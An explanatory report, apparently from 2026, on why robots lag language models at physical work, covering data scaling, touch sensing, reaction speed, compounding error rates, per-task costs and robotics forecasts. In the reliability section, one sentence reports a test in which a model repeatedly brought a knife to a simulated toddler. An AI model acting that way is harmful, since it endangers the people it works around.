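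People can make a robot's practice more efficient by taking over when it is about to fail and recording the correction. In clothes-folding experiments described by Ye and colleagues, extra expert demonstrations helped less and less, while corrections kept improving the policy. If this is typical, a few hours of well-chosen corrections could improve a robot more than many hours of ordinary demonstrations.

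Developers increasingly combine these sources. The training data in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), for example, includes 53,000 hours of human video, 11,000 hours of simulation and 8,000 hours from real robots.

### How much does more data help?

Zheng and colleagues trained policies on five amounts of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They then trained each policy on the same small set of robot demonstrations for tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and separating one card from a deck. Average task completion, counting partial credit, rose from 30% to 71% as the amount of video increased, with no sign of levelling off.

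The policies' error in predicting human hand movements followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

L is the error and D is the amount of video. The paper defines D in hours, but the error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Then every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, about 0.002. Starting from 1,000 hours, the first doubling takes another 1,000 hours and the fifth takes another 16,000. The formula would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, only three times the size of NVIDIA's collection, so the gain from each doubling has to shrink before then.

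The policy still needed robot data as well as human video. In another test, it learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. But it had first trained on 50 more hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras and similar tasks. It failed without that step or without the large video collection.

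Generalist also found that performance improves predictably with data, and in November 2025 it said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It probably meant that it could now collect as much data as it wanted, since it nearly doubled its collection over the next five months. Its smallest models stopped benefiting from more data, so making use of more data also requires larger models.

Its next model, GEN-1, had an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without the broad training. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. These averages match the results for servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist had also improved its training methods and let the robots learn from experience, so the larger collection explains only part of the gain. The company acknowledges that success rates on some other tasks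 are below 99%.

The Toyota Research Institute reported a more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then trained it further on one task at a time. They compared it with policies of the same design trained only on that task, using 1,800 trials with real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The judges of the real trials didn't know which policy they were watching, and matched the starting positions to a reference image.

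The pretrained policy matched a single-task policy with only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations. It did better at setting a breakfast table with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The benefit was clearest in unfamiliar conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, it was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers changed things such as the lighting, colours and camera positions.

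Performance rose smoothly as the researchers added pretraining data. But without further training on a specific task, the pretrained policy wasn't consistently better than policies trained on a single task. Broad training made the robots quicker to teach and more adaptable, but it didn't produce a robot that could follow instructions without further training, as language models can. Toyota's policy had a small language component and little data by the standards of 2026, so a larger policy trained on more data might do better.

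The Toyota researchers also warn that many results in robotics papers may be noise. If two policies each succeed in about half of 50 trials, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be luck. Simulation can also understate how well a robot performs. Two of Toyota's tasks unexpectedly went better on real robots than in simulation, in one case apparently because the simulator ended attempts too early.

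### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat hand-designed methods, but he doesn't think the public or investors will wait for it. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, then using the data from that work to improve them. Conventional methods include planning a path around obstacles and calculating the joint angles that put a gripper in the right place. Engineers can test and fix each part of such a system separately, which is hard to do with a single large neural network.

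His first example is Waymo, whose robotaxis combine learning with conventional engineering. Remote operators help when a car meets something unfamiliar. The cars collect data as they carry passengers, and Waymo uses it to improve their driving and add related skills, such as merging onto a highway.

The other example is Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, whose machines sort packages in warehouses. In four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. They still drop a package a few times an hour, which at that speed is a success rate of roughly 99%. Ambi later used the data to help teach its robots to stack packages.

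Rivière and Denain offer some support for this approach, finding that the robot tasks in commercial use are mostly simple and that purpose-built systems already do them well. But data from paid work tends to be narrow. A robot can learn a lot about boxes and bags from handling a hundred million packages, but very little about buttoning a shirt. It can expand from sorting to stacking because the two tasks involve the same objects. Getting from there to housework would take many such steps, and each new task would have to be useful enough that someone would pay for it before the robot was good at it.

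Roboticists disagree about how much to rely on engineering and how much on data, a heated debate that researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise in a companion article described by The Robot Report. The two approaches can support each other, since engineering helps a robot collect data that can later replace some of the engineering.

### What general models change

The performance of general language models suggests that robots don't need a vast record of physical action. Claude Opus 5 solved most of LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks in simulation without any demonstrations, largely by writing its own programs to take measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra can also handle some real objects, though OpenAI may have trained it on robot data.

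This shows that the second premise isn't true in general. A robot can learn from text, images and code what a task requires, which object is which, and how to turn a measured position into a movement, so it doesn't need millions of hours of robot recordings to learn these things.

The argument that a shortage of training data holds robots back is stronger for skills that depend on physical contact. On the standard manipulation tasks in Anthropic's July tests, a policy trained on robot data did better alone than with any language model supervising it.

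Even some contact skills may not need recordings, since Opus 5 could fit a simulated nut over a peg by writing code. But a nut and a peg are rigid and have shapes that are easy to describe. Writing a program that predicts how a crumpled shirt will move is much harder, so recordings and practice should matter more for cloth, food and cluttered cupboards.

General models can also help produce the missing data, even where their digital skill can't replace physical experience. Xiaomi had a vision-and-language model describe what happened in 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, because labelling them by hand wasn't feasible. The prediction error of Xiaomi's robot policy then fell steadily as the company used more data and larger models.

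But more data won't fix every failure. π0.7 already folded shirts about as well as experts controlling the same industrial arms, so training it on recordings of those experts would probably improve it little.

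## Why do speed, touch and reliability matter more in physical work?

A robot could drop a tray of glasses even if its model contained all the knowledge needed to carry it. The robot might react too late, be unable to detect that a glass was slipping, or have a worn-out gripper. More knowledge wouldn't solve these problems, and most of them hardly arise in work done on a computer.

### Reacting in time

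If a coding agent takes a minute to choose its next command, the program it is editing usually stays as it was. A robot balancing on two legs would be on the floor by then. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. In July 2026, language models answering without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They would need to be faster by a factor of

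83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208 to 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415

That is about eight or nine doublings in speed.

A rough calculation shows why the deadline is so strict. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with all its weight at a height h of 0.7 metres. If it starts with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g) ≈ 0.27 seconds

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh soon grows exponentially. A lean of one degree grows to 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. With 83 commands a second, the lean grows by less than 5% between commands, so small corrections are enough. A robot that gets one command every 2.5 seconds has fallen before the second command arrives.

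Many robots, such as those on wheels and arms bolted to a table, can usually stop without falling over while a model computes the next action. Berman and colleagues therefore consider it already plausible to use a language model to control a fixed arm in laboratory automation and light manufacturing. But the objects around an arm can still move, and a glass that slips off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that GPT-6 Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes to take over everything in robotics.

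Reacting late is a different problem from working slowly. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they don't consider this the main obstacle to using robots, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, which makes up for only part of the difference. A robot that takes four times as long as a person does five hours' worth of the person's work each day. It could still save money if it cost much less than the person. At home, a robot that tidies up while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person and be just as useful.

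### A slow planner and a fast policy

Engineers usually make a robot react in time by dividing the work between two models. A large, slow model chooses the next action, such as picking up the blue cup by its handle. A small, fast model then moves the arm, using new camera images and joint readings to correct the movement many times before the large model chooses another action. Roboticists call the large model "system two" and the small one "system one", after psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking.

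Some robots divide the work between a large model and a small policy because large models are slow. The biggest version of Google's RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, could produce only one to three commands a second, even running on four AI chips outside the robot. A small policy can also run on the robot itself, so it can keep working if the internet connection fails. GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on a robot.

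The part of the system that has to act quickly can be very simple. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Astra specifies how far and in what direction the gripper should move, and an ordinary controller moves it in up to ten steps of at most a centimetre each. One decision by the model can therefore move the gripper up to ten centimetres.

Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a three-level system run on RoboMME, a benchmark of manipulation tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of view. Astra chose each subgoal, π0.5 moved the arm, and a small vision-and-language model checked after each burst of movement whether the robot had reached the subgoal. The system succeeded in 79% of episodes. It called Astra only 3.6 times per episode on average, and an episode took 81 seconds.

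Astra did better on the same benchmark when it directed the gripper itself. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports success in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92%, using an average of 9.5 calls to the model. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the division of labour may not explain the whole gap. But a planner can't do much when its policy performs a movement badly, so a faster robot may also be less capable.

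Another option is to do all the slow reasoning in advance. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a system writes and rewrites a robot's control code in simulation until the code can do the task by itself. The finished code succeeds 70% of the time without a language model correcting it while the robot works. An earlier system needed up to 66 calls to a language model per attempt. However, the finished code may fail in situations that never came up in the simulation.

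These designs largely solve the speed problem for walking, because a pretrained policy can keep the robot upright while a language model chooses where to go. Using hands is harder, because even a fast policy can correct a bad grip only if it can detect it.

### What a hand senses

The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, which lets people distinguish shapes and textures. Others detect the stretching of the skin or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also register how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

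Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden show how much touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long to light it. She still knew how to light a match, and she could still see it and sense forces in the rest of her hand. This is only one person doing one task.

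A camera misses much of this information. A hand holding a steel mug looks almost the same whether it is squeezing gently or hard, because the steel doesn't visibly bend. The fingers also hide the points of contact, where slipping begins. By the time a camera shows the mug moving, the grip may already have failed.

### Can cameras replace touch?

Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video, however much companies collect. He says machine learning succeeded at turning speech into text, labelling images and generating language after engineers had found, for each task, a way to represent the raw signal while keeping the parts people need. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to compress a voice so that a distant listener could still understand it.

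People have no established way to record a touch, store it, send it and play it back. Since human dexterity depends heavily on touch, Brooks concludes that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data. He names Figure and Tesla, which both announced plans to train robots this way in 2025.

He also suspects robots are learning the wrong thing, because a policy goes straight from current sensor readings to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as grasping the match and then turning it round, and use touch to adjust the plan as they go.

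The best reply to Brooks comes from Holson, his colleague at the company Robust.AI, who designed the household challenges. Brooks supports his case by quoting Holson's complaint that robots trained on demonstrations had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, little control over individual fingers, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. About three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence's robots managed the key and peanut butter tasks using only cameras. Holson then told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision and simple grippers.

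Rivière and Denain found other examples of precise work. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, though each took 27 seconds. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. But the robots do the same job on every pack, and we can't tell from CATL's claim whether cameras alone would be enough.

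Brooks underestimated how much robots could learn to do by sight. Cameras can work well when force has a visible effect, such as a knife bending, and when the robot can practise with the same objects. His argument is stronger for objects that are fragile, slippery or out of view, like keys at the bottom of a bag. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and the robots that laced shoes took four to five times as long. The woman with numb fingertips slowed down by a similar factor, although robots are slow for other reasons too.

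People who build robots for factories also consider touch a serious problem. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November that AI models are still not very good at physical contact, a gap he called the "last few millimetres", 古月 reports. The supplier 均胜灵犀 told Chinese media that robot hands aren't yet widely used on production lines partly because the industry lacks stable, trustworthy touch data for controlling a robot's movements.

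Researchers are starting to collect such data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. When the wearer moves a finger, the robot's finger moves too, and its touch sensors record the contact. The wearer can feel resistance at the joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond video, but far from capturing everything a hand senses.

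A more direct test of Brooks's argument would be to train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, one with touch readings and one without, and then try both on unfamiliar objects such as wet glasses and ripe fruit. If the copy without touch did just as well, Brooks would be wrong about these objects as well as about keys and peanut butter.

### Hands that wear out

Even a good sense of touch is useless if the sensors break. Some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single fingertip. Human skin repairs itself as it wears, but according to Newman, nobody has made these tiny sensors tough enough for heavy use.

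Replacing the hands is expensive. 古月 reports prices from somewhat over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand for an advanced hand with touch sensors, and a life of only a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. Suppose a hand costs 150,000 yuan and works 20 hours a day for 60 days. The cost of the hand alone is

150,000 ÷ (20 × 60) = 125 yuan per hour

or about $18, before paying for the rest of the robot. Cheaper hands don't necessarily help. One robotics company said that a hand from a pair costing under 10,000 yuan broke after picking up a five-kilogram object about 50 times.

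A robot can make up for its slowness by working longer hours, but the extra hours wear out its hands sooner. A language model can run all day without this kind of wear, and if a server fails, another can take over.

Most working robots don't have delicate fingers. Engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant kind of robot hand. Another common design picks things up with suction cups. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

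A simple gripper is often enough if people change the work to suit it. Soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together, so suction is now the fastest and easiest way to pick up many parcels. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots in its largest warehouse, near Toronto, which handles nearly half of its online orders. Redesigning a workplace can therefore remove the need for human-like hands. But few people would rebuild their kitchen for a robot, and a humanoid's main selling point is that it should work without such changes.

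### How small error rates add up

A robot that rarely makes mistakes can still be bad at long jobs. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

At 99% per step, ten steps succeed 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, and a hundred steps succeed only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To complete ten steps 99% of the time, each step needs a success rate of

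p = 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 99.9%

So the robot can fail at only one step in 1,000, instead of one in 100. If the task has a hundred steps, it can fail at only about one in 10,000.

Xiaomi's nut-loading robots, which still fail 2% of the time, would need a twentyfold improvement to reach 99.9%.

The formula applies to digital work too, and a large program takes far more than a hundred steps. Coding agents can nevertheless finish such programs because they can usually undo a mistake and try again. The following table shows how much this helps in a job of a hundred steps, each with a 99% success rate:

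| What happens after a failed step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 37% |
| One second attempt, but half of failures break something | 60% |
| One second attempt after any failure | 99% |

A coding agent is often close to the bottom row. It can test a change in a separate copy of the program, read the error message and restore the saved version if the change makes things worse. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup. The 99% figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and a model that misunderstands the problem may fail the same way again.

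A robot that reaches for a plate and misses can try again, but if it drops and breaks the plate, reasoning can't undo the damage. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid benchmark, a robot that slides the wrong bead on an abacus can slide it back. But in the coffee task, it has to pour at least 150 ml of water through a dripper and spill no more than 5%, and it can't recover what it spills.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because researchers restore the scene after each attempt. Berman and colleagues reset their simulated robots between attempts at balancing, but a physical robot might have needed repairs before its second attempt. Only a few models ever achieved a robust balance on the first attempt.

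Zheng Zhongbin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says that a demonstration shows a robot's best performance, but a factory needs the robot to meet the production line's standard under the worst conditions. According to 古月, a robot may stop if a box is a few centimetres out of place or sunlight reflects off a window, while a human worker would glance at the problem and adjust.

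Mistakes that could injure someone must be much rarer still. Dexterity, a company that sells robots, says that a robot performing 300 actions an hour needs 99.9995% confidence in every action to go a month without a safety incident. That figure is too low if the robot runs day and night. It would perform 216,000 actions in 30 days, so at 99.9995% it would average about one incident and have only a 34% chance of avoiding one. To have a 99% chance of a month without incident, it could fail only about once in 21 million actions.

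No language model has shown anything like that reliability. In the December tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one model repeatedly brought a knife to a simulated toddler. Dexterity, a company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that a single AI model can't be reliable enough and that the rest of the system has to limit every action. For example, a robot that can't press hard or move fast will do less damage when its model is wrong.

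Many jobs also tolerate errors. A robot that drifts off course while crossing a room can use its next camera image to correct the error before it grows. A robot can also stop and call for help, as Amazon's Vulcan arm does. If it detects the problem before it breaks something, the failure causes only a short delay. Such a robot can be useful well before it is reliable enough to work alone.

### The price of a finished task

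Failures cost money even when nothing breaks. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the leading language model fully finishes about one in ten. Playground puts each completed task at about 30 minutes and $115 in model costs. If failed attempts take as long and cost as much as successful ones, the robot needs ten attempts on average, each taking about three minutes and costing about $11.50.

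A model that never failed would therefore still cost $11.50 per task, which would pay for 23 minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. Working longer hours doesn't reduce the cost per task either. In a 20-hour day, the robot would finish 40 of these tasks at a total cost of $460.

These are the hardest tasks, and the cost varies widely with the task and the set-up. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports that NVIDIA tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks. In the most successful set-up, Astra worked as an agent and completed 74.8% of attempts at $36.40 per success. A simpler set-up that kept no memory between calls completed 66.3% at $1.96 per success. For every 100 attempts, the agent set-up cost about $2,600 more and produced 8.5 more successes, so each extra success cost about $305. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found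 a similar pattern on the same tasks, where ten times the standard budget raised Astra's success rate from 57.1% to 69.2%.

Letting a model write programs can raise its success rate at a moderate cost. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Astra succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on the simulated version of RoboDojo when it wrote programs and 22.5% when it chose each gripper position directly. The programs also had better tools for locating objects, and Astra reasoned for longer, so writing programs may explain only part of the improvement. An attempt cost about $2.40. The RoboMME episodes in which Astra directed the gripper cost $0.39 each, while Toropov paid about $5 per episode to have it sort objects with a real two-armed robot.

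Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of a finished task:

| GPT-6 Astra's task | Success rate | Model cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated memory tasks (*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*) | 92.1% | $0.42 |
| RoboLab-120 in simulation, simpler set-up (数码选购课) | 66.3% | $1.96 |
| RoboDojo in simulation, writing programs (*Fewer Tokens, Better Action*) | 51.6% | $4.65 |
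| Picking and sorting real objects (Toropov) | 90% | $5.60 |
| RoboLab-120 in simulation, full agent (数码选购课) | 74.8% | $36.40 |

Most of these tasks involve moving a few objects, which a person could often do in well under a minute. At $30 an hour, a minute of labor costs $0.50. Only the memory tasks cost less than that, and the figures don't include the robot, repairs or supervision.

These prices are likely to fall. 数码选购课 compares robots with customer-service chatbots. The chatbots cost more per conversation than human staff until companies learned to send easy questions to small models and reuse earlier answers. A robot could likewise run a small policy most of the time and use a large model only for planning and unexpected problems. Faster inference would shorten the pauses between movements, and a more reliable model would reduce the number of wasted attempts.

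For repetitive work, the large model may not need to run once the robot has learned the job. If it costs $1,000 for a model to write and test a control program that a factory then uses 100,000 times, the model adds one cent to the cost of each task. A household robot would have fewer chances to reuse a program because household messes are rarely the same.

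## How soon could physical ability catch up with digital ability?

Robots could match people at physical work and still be far behind what language models do on a computer, because digital ability is rising too. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the gap may widen for a while even if robots improve quickly. Most forecasts about robots concern the more modest goal of matching people at physical tasks.

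### The case for a short gap

People who expect robots to reach that goal within a few years can argue as follows:

1. Robot control has improved much faster since September 2026, and the new pace will last.
2. General models already bring planning and spatial skill, so robots have less left to learn.
3. AI can speed up robotics research by writing simulations, training code and robot designs.
4. Investors will pay for the factories.
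5. Therefore robots will soon do most physical tasks as well as people.

Most of the evidence for a faster pace comes from Playground, which measures the leading system's odds of outscoring π0, the best robot policy in its index in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September.

Playground also projects both rates a year ahead for the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on which the top language model now finishes about one in ten tasks. If the pace since September holds, the model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at three minutes and $12 each. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter, at roughly 12 minutes and $46 each. If the odds doubled every ten weeks, it would finish about half, based on interpolation between the two projections.

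The faster projection depends on very little data. From early September to early November, four successive leaders had odds of around 20 to 1. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1. These two releases added 281 rating points in eight days, which multiplies the odds by 10^(281/400) ≈ 5. The odds rose about ninefold over the whole three months, so everything else accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. Playground fitted a smooth curve to a flat stretch followed by a jump. Extending that curve for a year would require about ten more doublings, a further rise of more than a thousandfold.

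Dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower rate. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models for robots. If so, performance could jump once, because the first round of training captures the easy gains, or it could keep improving for a long time, as it has in coding. Three months is too short to tell which.

Success on a benchmark is also easier than success at work, where a plumber, for example, often has to do something nobody has demonstrated. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes eight tasks that test whether a policy can follow unfamiliar instructions, but the skills they require all appear in the training data in other contexts.

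The claim that general models leave robots with less to learn has better support. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, and that Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well become good at both reasoning and movement. But the simulated humanoid's failures with dishes and laundry showed that planning and spatial skill haven't yet been enough for housework.

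AI is already speeding up some robotics research. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to create simulated environments and training data. FutureFive Australia reports NVIDIA's claim that its tool for generating artificial robot motions cut a model's development time from three months to 36 hours. That is about 60 times faster, but the claim is about NVIDIA's own product and covers only one stage of building a robot.

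Lifland and colleagues cite a broader estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, though, so robotics may speed up less. GPT-6 Astra can draw a detailed car transmission, but an engineer has to make and run a new gear to find out how long it will last.

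Money is less likely to be the obstacle. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms, an industrial AI company that favours specialised machines over humanoids. These investments show confidence, but Tesla may make fewer robots than planned, and even a million would be a poor investment if their models couldn't do useful work.

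### The case for a long gap

The opposing argument is mostly about what happens after a robot first succeeds in a laboratory:

1. Someone has to build, power and repair every robot, whereas a company can copy a model almost instantly.
2. Rare failures appear only after long use, so removing them takes years.
3. Homes and workplaces vary, so a skill that works in one may fail in another.
4. Therefore robots will take a decade or more to spread, even after they can do the tasks.

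Upkeep is a serious problem for current humanoids. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) reports that the Unitree G1 overheats and has to rest. A year or two ago, it could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before resting for 30 to 60. It can now work for five to 15 minutes with ten minutes of rest, which raises its share of time spent working from at most 14% to between 33% and 60%. That is quick progress, but the robot still needs frequent breaks. The G1 is cheap, and better parts might avoid much of the problem.

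Cost is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

Prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Forty years at that rate would leave them at 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30% of today's level. If prices fell by 20% a year instead, they would reach that level in five and a half years. The 40-year figure therefore assumes that the past trend continues, and mass production of humanoids is an attempt to speed up the decline.

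Cheaper robots may not be enough, because Understanding AI says a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. The rest includes setup and training. Tasks surrounding the main job also add to the cost. A robot can weld, for example, but 최 says that automating the whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

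Rare failures can be hard to find. Several of Agility Robotics' humanoids worked for a while and then began to fall over when they crouched. If they stood up again, they worked normally. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable.

More robots can shorten some of this testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, a company needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At three minutes each, that takes one robot 150 hours, but 100 robots can do it in an hour and a half. Finding out what happens to a cable after six months of use still takes six months, even with 100 robots, unless engineers can speed up the wear in a test rig. AI might diagnose a fault in minutes, but only after the fault appears.

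The argument from variety has weakened the most. In May, at a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, Understanding AI's reporter saw a Galbot robot that needed five minutes of training for every new item. By late August, two other companies, Generalist and Skild AI, said that their latest models could learn a new task from one demonstration. Epoch AI found early signs that adapting a broadly trained robotics model is becoming better than training a new one for each task, a shift that language modelling went through last decade. Coding agents have since handled rearranged simulated scenes with no demonstrations.

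Robots still struggle with the variety in real homes, where Figure's robots failed in 44% of their trials in September. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling new conditions seems to take about ten times as much data.

Long jobs are also difficult, because one of the best robot models can remember at most 15 minutes of its own actions, and rebuilding an engine takes hours. Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning while companies like his build skills that last five to ten minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI doubts that the work divides so neatly, because people often change the plan when a small step reveals something new, such as a rusted bolt.

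### What self-driving cars suggest

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a physical skill going from demonstration to daily use. Google's project, now Waymo, had cars on public roads in 2009, but Holson notes that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins recently wrote that robot manipulation feels the way self-driving did in 2015. If the comparison held exactly, ordinary customers would get capable robots in about 2035.

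The service has kept growing since then, but not smoothly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened to the public in three more cities in September 2026, bringing its total to 14. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier. Earlier in the year, Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Nearly half its miles in the third quarter carried no passenger, and 17 years after the first road tests, remote staff still helped a stopped driverless car about four times for every 100 rides.

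*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* uses Waymo to distinguish the invention of a technology from its spread. Even after a sudden breakthrough in robotics, robots would spread slowly because factories, laws and habits take time to change. Electric power, for instance, took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

The comparison with self-driving cars may be too pessimistic for robots in warehouses and factories. A robotaxi is of little use until it can handle nearly everything it meets on a trip, and its mistakes can kill. A robot arm can start with one easy task behind a fence and stop when its confidence is low. Engineers working on self-driving cars in 2015 also had no general AI models to write their software or interpret unusual scenes.

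An estimate based on Waymo may be too optimistic for home robots. Waymo could start with cars, which other companies had been making and repairing for a century, but nobody yet makes robot hands that last for years in constant use. Housework also involves hundreds of tasks rather than the single task of driving, and homes lack the shared rules that roads have. A gap of about nine years is a reasonable guess for a home robot that does several chores well, though many robots for narrower jobs should arrive much sooner.

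### Forecasts that have come due

Past forecasts were wrong in both directions. For comparison, the following table includes a forecast about purely digital work from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts predicted the length of the longest software tasks an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert.

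| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Wall Street analyst, 1983: the real market for personal robots is ten years away | 1993 | Much too optimistic |
| South Korea's communications minister, 2005: every Korean household will have a robot | 2020 | Much too optimistic |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project, 2015: his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | About 2020 | Too optimistic |
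| Ford, 2016: it will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel | 2021 | Too optimistic |
| Lyft's president, 2016: autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Much too optimistic |
| Benjie Holson, 2025: his hardest household challenges will take 12 to 18 months | 2026–27 | Too pessimistic: robots did most of the list in about three months |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4-hour software tasks | End of 2026 | Probably too pessimistic: a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May |

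The optimistic forecasts were all about products in everyday use. The two that were, or probably were, too pessimistic were about what a system could do in a test. This fits the view that laboratory results now come quickly and products come late. But the list isn't a fair sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed, and several of the forecasts came from companies with something to sell.

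Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected many more predictions of household or general-purpose robots and joked that robotics is "always about a decade away". Repeated failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident dates, but not evidence that such robots will never be built. Robots running 2026 models can do things in unfamiliar rooms that no robot could do in 1983 or 2005.

Holson responded to the fast results with a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution. Figure's robots made beds in some of their September trials, though not necessarily under Holson's rules. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* also listed some of the original challenges as still open, such as hanging up a dress shirt and peeling an orange without a tool.

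### Forecasts still open

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has made one of the most specific optimistic forecasts. 古月 reports that on 4 November 2026 he called 2027 a likely turning point for the robotics industry. He had earlier defined robotics' "GPT moment" as a robot completing about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings from spoken or written instructions. He now says the best models are very close to this, and expects the remaining problems with physical contact to take one to three years to solve.

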